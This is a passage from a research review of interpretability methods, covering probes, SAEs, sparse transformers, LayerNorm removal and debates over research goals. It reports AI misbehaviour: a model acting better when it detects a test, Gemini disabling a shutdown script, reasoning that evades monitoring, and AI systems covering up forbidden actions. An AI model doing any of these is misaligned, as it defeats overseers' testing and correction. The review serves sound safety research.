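A linear probe is trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests, whereas an SAE is not trained to find a feature that separates them. The result is therefore evidence against using SAEs when researchers know what they want to detect and have labelled examples, but much weaker evidence against using them for discovery.

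### Steering against evaluation awareness

Steering has been more useful in safety testing, where prompting may not work. Some models detect that a test scenario is artificial, and may behave better as a result. Telling such a model that the scenario is real could easily make it more likely to treat the scenario as a test.

Anthropic faced this problem with its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers steered against the model's internal representations of being tested, measured misalignment rose from 0% to roughly 8%, so the original score was apparently too favourable.

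The rise was useful because the aim was to measure the model's behaviour more accurately, so some loss of performance mattered less than it would in a product. The 8% isn't necessarily the rate in real use, however, because a large enough change to the activations can make a model behave badly for unrelated reasons. The result should therefore be compared with the effect of random directions of the same size. Even a clear difference would not establish that the steered directions represent only the awareness of being tested, since they might also affect caution in general.

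### Extracting a circuit as a smaller model

Knowing which components a task needs could also reduce the compute a model uses, if developers can delete the rest. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) tested this on GPT-2 small. Ordinary circuit discovery doesn't produce a faster model, because the ablated components remain in the model and the code that overrides them adds work. Simply deleting everything outside a known circuit gave disastrous results.

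Their method searches backwards from the last layer, like ACDC, but it tests whole heads and MLP layers instead of edges. If replacing a component with its mean output on prompts from the task changes the predictions by less than a threshold, the method permanently deletes the component and keeps the mean as a constant. The model needs no further training.

They tested three tasks: predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym, the name task, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They repeated each extraction five times with different prompts. The table gives the average accuracy and the share of parameters removed:

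| Task | Heads removed: accuracy | Heads removed: reduction | Heads and MLP layers removed: accuracy | Heads and MLP layers removed: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | 99.9% | 32.9% | 78.6% | 63.7% |
| Names | 100.0% | 28.7% | 96.5% | 72.3% |
| Years | 100.0% | 32.7% | 99.8% | 82.8% |

Removing only heads barely reduced accuracy, but it can't remove more than a third of the parameters counted here, because the MLP layers hold the rest. Removing MLP layers as well eliminated many more parameters, but lowered accuracy by about 21 points on acronyms and 3.5 points on names. The percentages exclude the embedding matrices, which hold about a third of the full model's parameters. With them included, the largest reduction would be about 57% instead of 82.8%.

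García-Carrasco and colleagues report that the smaller models also run faster. They compared these models with small transformers trained from scratch to imitate GPT-2 small. The transformers trained from scratch scored only about 2% on the name task, but they are a weak baseline because they had just 150 training examples. A stronger baseline would be the pretrained model with the same number of parameters removed and then fine-tuned.

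The extracted models differed from the circuits that researchers had found by hand. On the name task, the smallest model kept only about 36% of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Some of the missing heads may be backups, and others may have outputs that a constant can replace on this narrow set of prompts. A component can therefore belong in an explanation of the full model without being needed in a smaller model for the same task.

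The savings also depend on using the model for one narrow task. Each constant is an average over prompts of a fixed length from that task, so the extracted model may fail on slightly different sentences. All three tasks require only a single token from a small 2019 model, and few people need a model that does nothing else. To be useful in practice, the method would have to work on longer answers and newer models.

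## What interpretability costs in performance, and what research should aim for

Researchers can build general models that are easier to analyse, instead of extracting a circuit for one narrow task, but these models are usually less accurate or need more computation. Researchers also face a trade-off in how they use their time, because the work that best explains a model may not make AI systems safer soonest.

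### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI whose neurons each have only a few connections. They hoped this would reduce superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

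After every step, the training procedure sets all but the largest weights (in magnitude) in each matrix to zero. If a matrix held the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −1.2 and the rule kept half of them, only 0.9 and −1.2 would stay. The zeroed weights still receive updates, so they can become nonzero again later. Training starts with a dense model, and the share of nonzero weights falls gradually, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

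The training data was Python code. The team wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right token. The circuits consist of single neurons and single channels (individual numbers in the residual stream or in a head's vectors), which are much smaller units than whole heads. The team set everything outside the circuit to its mean value over the general training data. This is a stricter test than that of Wang and colleagues, who used the mean over similar prompts.

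The circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training data. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task. Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how the team counted edges. Their method for finding circuits deletes neurons and channels rather than individual edges, and they counted every nonzero weight between the neurons and channels that remained. In a dense model, that includes weights too small to matter.

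The circuits themselves are better evidence. In the nine-edge circuit that closes strings, one neuron in the first MLP layer detects quotes, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

In another task, the model has to close a list with "]" or a nested list with "]]". One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere. Over 10 tokens, the average is 0.2 with two open brackets and 0.1 with one, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, which should make the model mistake it for a flat list.

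Gao and colleagues confirmed this prediction on the complete model, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the model close a flat list with "]]" by putting extra open brackets in a comment before it. Correct predictions about new inputs are stronger evidence that a circuit is understood than its small size, because a small circuit could still be hard to understand.

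The team chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit is also more complicated than the description suggests. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the explanation have another 1,217. The team doubts that anyone could trace it without already knowing which task to look for.

### The cost of sparsity

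Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The 16-fold comparison doesn't reflect this extra computation because it matches the models on loss. At a fixed total number of parameters, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Making it wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant shrinks its circuits and lowers its loss, but it also takes more computation unless the software can skip the zero weights efficiently.

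Gao and colleagues have not scaled their sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. They suggest using sparse models to learn what to look for in dense ones.

To connect a sparse model to an existing dense one, researchers trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at every attention and MLP layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quote type and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These two hand-picked cases show that the translated directions can influence the dense model's output, but not that the dense model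 uses the same circuit, since a patch can also work through a pathway that is normally dormant.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and looks for an explanation of each weight. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers have one, unlike in dense models such as Pythia-70M. It also concludes that a large fraction of all parameters are explainable, but this includes the zeros. If only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 99.9% of the weights count as explainable automatically, so only the result for nonzero weights is informative.

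### Removing layer normalization

A much cheaper change is to remove layer normalization, the step that rescales the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer and before the final logits. For a vector $x$, it computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Dividing by $\sigma$ complicates analysis because every component affects $\sigma$ and so changes how much the others contribute, which is one source of self-repair.

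Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed the step from GPT-2 small. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to all four GPT-2 models, the largest of which has 1.5 billion parameters. They made the step linear by replacing $\sigma$ with a constant equal to its average over many tokens.

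Replacing every $\sigma$ at once ruins the model, so they replaced them gradually during further training on web text. They started with the normalization before each MLP layer, then did the attention layers and finally the last normalization before the logits, waiting for the loss to settle after each removal. They also added a penalty for differences in $\sigma$ between token positions, so that a single constant would suit most tokens. The process took 300 to 800 training steps.

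They compared the results with the original models and with a control that had the same number of extra training steps but kept its normalization. The table gives the loss in nats on text from the Pile, a large public dataset, after filtering out sequences that contain tokens absent from the fine-tuning data:

| Model | Original | Control | Without normalization | Increase over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
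| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 |

Baroni and colleagues report the increase in loss over the best model in each row, which here is always the original. This shows how much performance someone gives up by choosing a different model, but it includes the effect of the extra training. Comparing against the control better isolates the effect of removing normalization, although the models without normalization also had the additional penalty. Even the largest increase, 0.065 nats, lowers the probability of the right token by only about 6% on average. Training for longer didn't close the gap.

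The filtering hides a more serious failure. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without normalization had an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.4 for the original. Its median loss was only slightly higher, at 1.09 compared with 1.01, so the model fails catastrophically on a few sequences and works normally on the rest.

The models without normalization are also overconfident. GPT-2 has neurons in its last MLP layer that regulate confidence by changing $\sigma$. Ablating the three most important ones raised the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalization. This supports the idea that these neurons work through normalization, but the model that is easier to interpret therefore lacks a mechanism researchers might want to study in the original.

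### Which analyses become exact

Removing normalization fixes $\sigma$, which makes direct logit attribution exact. This method estimates a component's direct contribution to a logit by holding the final $\sigma$ at its value in the intact run, but the true direct effect also includes the change in $\sigma$ when the component is removed. With normalization, the estimate was off by an average of 49% of the size of the true effect across the attention heads in GPT-2 small.

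Attribution patching was about as inaccurate without normalization as with it, although researchers had often blamed normalization for its errors. Baroni and colleagues compared it with exact patching on 480 prompts from the name task, using the residual stream, where the estimates are known to be poor. The errors therefore seem to have another source, perhaps the attention softmax, which Kramár and colleagues had already identified as one.

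Removing normalization reduces performance only slightly, but it also improves interpretability only to a limited extent. It makes one common measurement exact but leaves the attention softmax and the nonlinear MLP layers in place. Weight sparsity can make a whole computation readable, but it reduces performance far more. Normalization removal has also been tested only on GPT-2, and it became unstable often enough that the larger models needed a lot of tuning.

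### The case for proxy tasks

Both projects assume that a more complete explanation of a model is worth some sacrifice. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) question how much of the field's effort should go into seeking such explanations. In December 2025, they announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work more directly on making advanced AI safe.

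They recommend starting from a real goal and choosing a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. For example, if the goal is to catch future models that hide their aims, researchers could train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether colleagues can find it without being told what it is. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had made progress.

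Their main example is their own work on SAEs. They spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations with less error, but couldn't say what a given error meant or how low it had to be. They learned more from practical tests, such as the one described in the previous section, where SAEs did poorly at detecting harmful requests. They still consider SAEs useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

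They also advise trying simple methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read its written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added an instruction that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

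Clarifying the instruction was a causal intervention on the prompt, and it took far less work than tracing a circuit. But it also made the instruction stronger, so a model that was resisting for another reason might have complied too. The evidence that the model was confused therefore comes largely from its written reasoning.

Nanda and colleagues argue that too many researchers pursue ambitious reverse-engineering because they enjoy it, though they don't think it should stop. They also argue that projects on tiny models such as GPT-2 small need an especially good reason, since the findings may not carry over to frontier models. This concern applies to much of the evidence in this report. Their argument also depends partly on their view that artificial general intelligence may arrive fairly soon.

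### Anthropic's shift towards present safety work

A year later, Anthropic announced a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). Its interpretability team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. The team now gives more weight to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

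One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers need to find out why they did so.

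The two teams have similar aims, but Lindsey's first reason weakens part of DeepMind's case for simple methods. Reading the reasoning was enough to form a hypothesis about Gemini, but it may not be enough for a model that does more of its thinking internally. Researchers would then more often need methods that use activations, though these could still be simple, such as probes.

The teams also use tasks differently. Nanda and colleagues describe Lindsey's group as exploring an interesting behaviour freely and using an objective task mainly to check the result at the end. They consider that group unusually successful, but doubt that most researchers could work this way without wasting months.

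### What targeted work might miss

Critics of the DeepMind post argue that nobody can plan the most important discoveries in advance. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be used for, and would have been less likely to pursue them if they had needed results within ten years. Nanda and colleagues concede that open-ended research may produce more of the rare, very large successes, and they want some of the field to continue it.

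The historical examples don't show how many curious scientists found nothing, so we can't use them to decide how much exploratory work to fund. Some findings in interpretability are more direct evidence that exploration is useful. Researchers using SAEs found that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place, and sometimes plan ahead. A project that started with a fixed list of things to detect might have missed both.

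Another objection is that judging interpretability by task scores rewards the wrong methods. Methods that look inside a model have to compete with prompting and other methods that require less work. Over time, researchers may keep whatever raises the score, even if it explains nothing. For instance, a language model can learn to describe another model's activations in words. One such method can describe things the activation doesn't contain, as its developers acknowledge, and they can't tell which part of the activation led to a description. The method might do well on a safety benchmark without giving researchers any reliable knowledge about the model.

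This worry about incentives is reasonable, but it applies mainly to tasks that measure control. AxBench, for example, can show that prompting steers a model better than an SAE feature does, but not how the model represents the concept. Nanda and colleagues also accept proxy tasks that test understanding, such as predicting what a model will do in a new situation, and the prediction about long lists would be one such task. Because a method can pass such a test for shallow reasons, it has to be compared with a simpler predictor, as Huang, Tao and colleagues did when they used causal variables to predict mistakes.

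### Neurons as units of explanation

The strongest recent case for continuing with reverse-engineering comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary neurons are easier to understand than researchers thought, which would reduce the need to train sparse models or build SAEs. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token.

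They ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these blocks on each run, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Which activations remain depends on the input, so this doesn't show the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons. A small rise in loss can accompany a large drop in ability, as happened when Zhao and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid. Tigges and colleagues describe the effects on capabilities as modest, but the loss figure alone doesn't establish that.

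They then traced what drives each neuron and how later neurons use its output, and grouped these uses into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. This test is more useful than listing the texts that activate a neuron, since texts on different subjects can require the same computation.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, and the team checked whether the descriptions could predict the activations:

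- A language model that read the description could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.
- Agents could write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "places in the United States" might score highly for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. Text about Utah would be a harder test. The 73% is a share of what the best possible simulation could restore. If ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and the best simulation could recover 0.08 of that, the description recovers about 0.058. The simulation result also covers only strong activations, where the descriptions work best.

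These tests are still much better than asking whether a description looks plausible, and they matter especially because Goodfire's broader claims are open to interpretation. In an earlier essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata estimated from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job. He argues that neurons which seem to mix unrelated concepts have often grown by generalising. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Almost any mixture could count as one job if "job" is defined loosely enough, so the claim should be tested with predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

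In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that some OpenAI employees treated that essay as a historic breakthrough, while interpretability researchers were reportedly much less excited. He considers it important work but points out that the apparent jump in interpretable neurons from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. He also sees no reason to conclude that interpretability will soon be solved.

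Even a complete list of accurate neuron descriptions could leave researchers unsure how the model combines the neurons. Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits varied greatly between examples of the same task. Cammarata expects understanding how neurons work together to become easier as more of the network is explained, because each explanation limits the possible explanations of neighbouring parts. Tigges and colleagues have shown that concise descriptions have predictive value, but they have not shown that researchers can build up an understanding of a whole network this way.

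### Evidence and goals in the dispute

Experiments can test several of these disagreements. Researchers can check neuron descriptions against closely related texts, and see whether ablating a neuron changes the behaviour the description predicts. They can use bridges on many more tasks to see whether dense models share the mechanisms of sparse ones. They can also plant hidden goals in models and give two groups of investigators the same amount of time to find them, with only one group allowed to look at the activations. If the group with access does no better, the extra work of using activations is hard to justify for finding hidden goals.

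Comparing curiosity-driven and targeted research as whole strategies is much harder, because their projects differ in many ways and a discovery may take years to prove useful. How soon advanced AI will arrive is also a factual question, but research groups have to choose their projects before they know the answer.

Other disagreements are about goals. A developer who needs to monitor a model next month can reasonably prefer a probe that works to an accurate explanation that doesn't improve detection, while a scientist who wants to know how the model computes its answer can also reasonably prefer the explanation. Commenters on the DeepMind post also disagreed about what safety research should aim for. Some saw the new approach as giving up on a fundamental solution, while others thought that many modest improvements could substantially reduce the risk. Better experiments can show how much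 each method contributes, but people will still have to judge how much risk is acceptable and how much an explanation is worth for its own sake.
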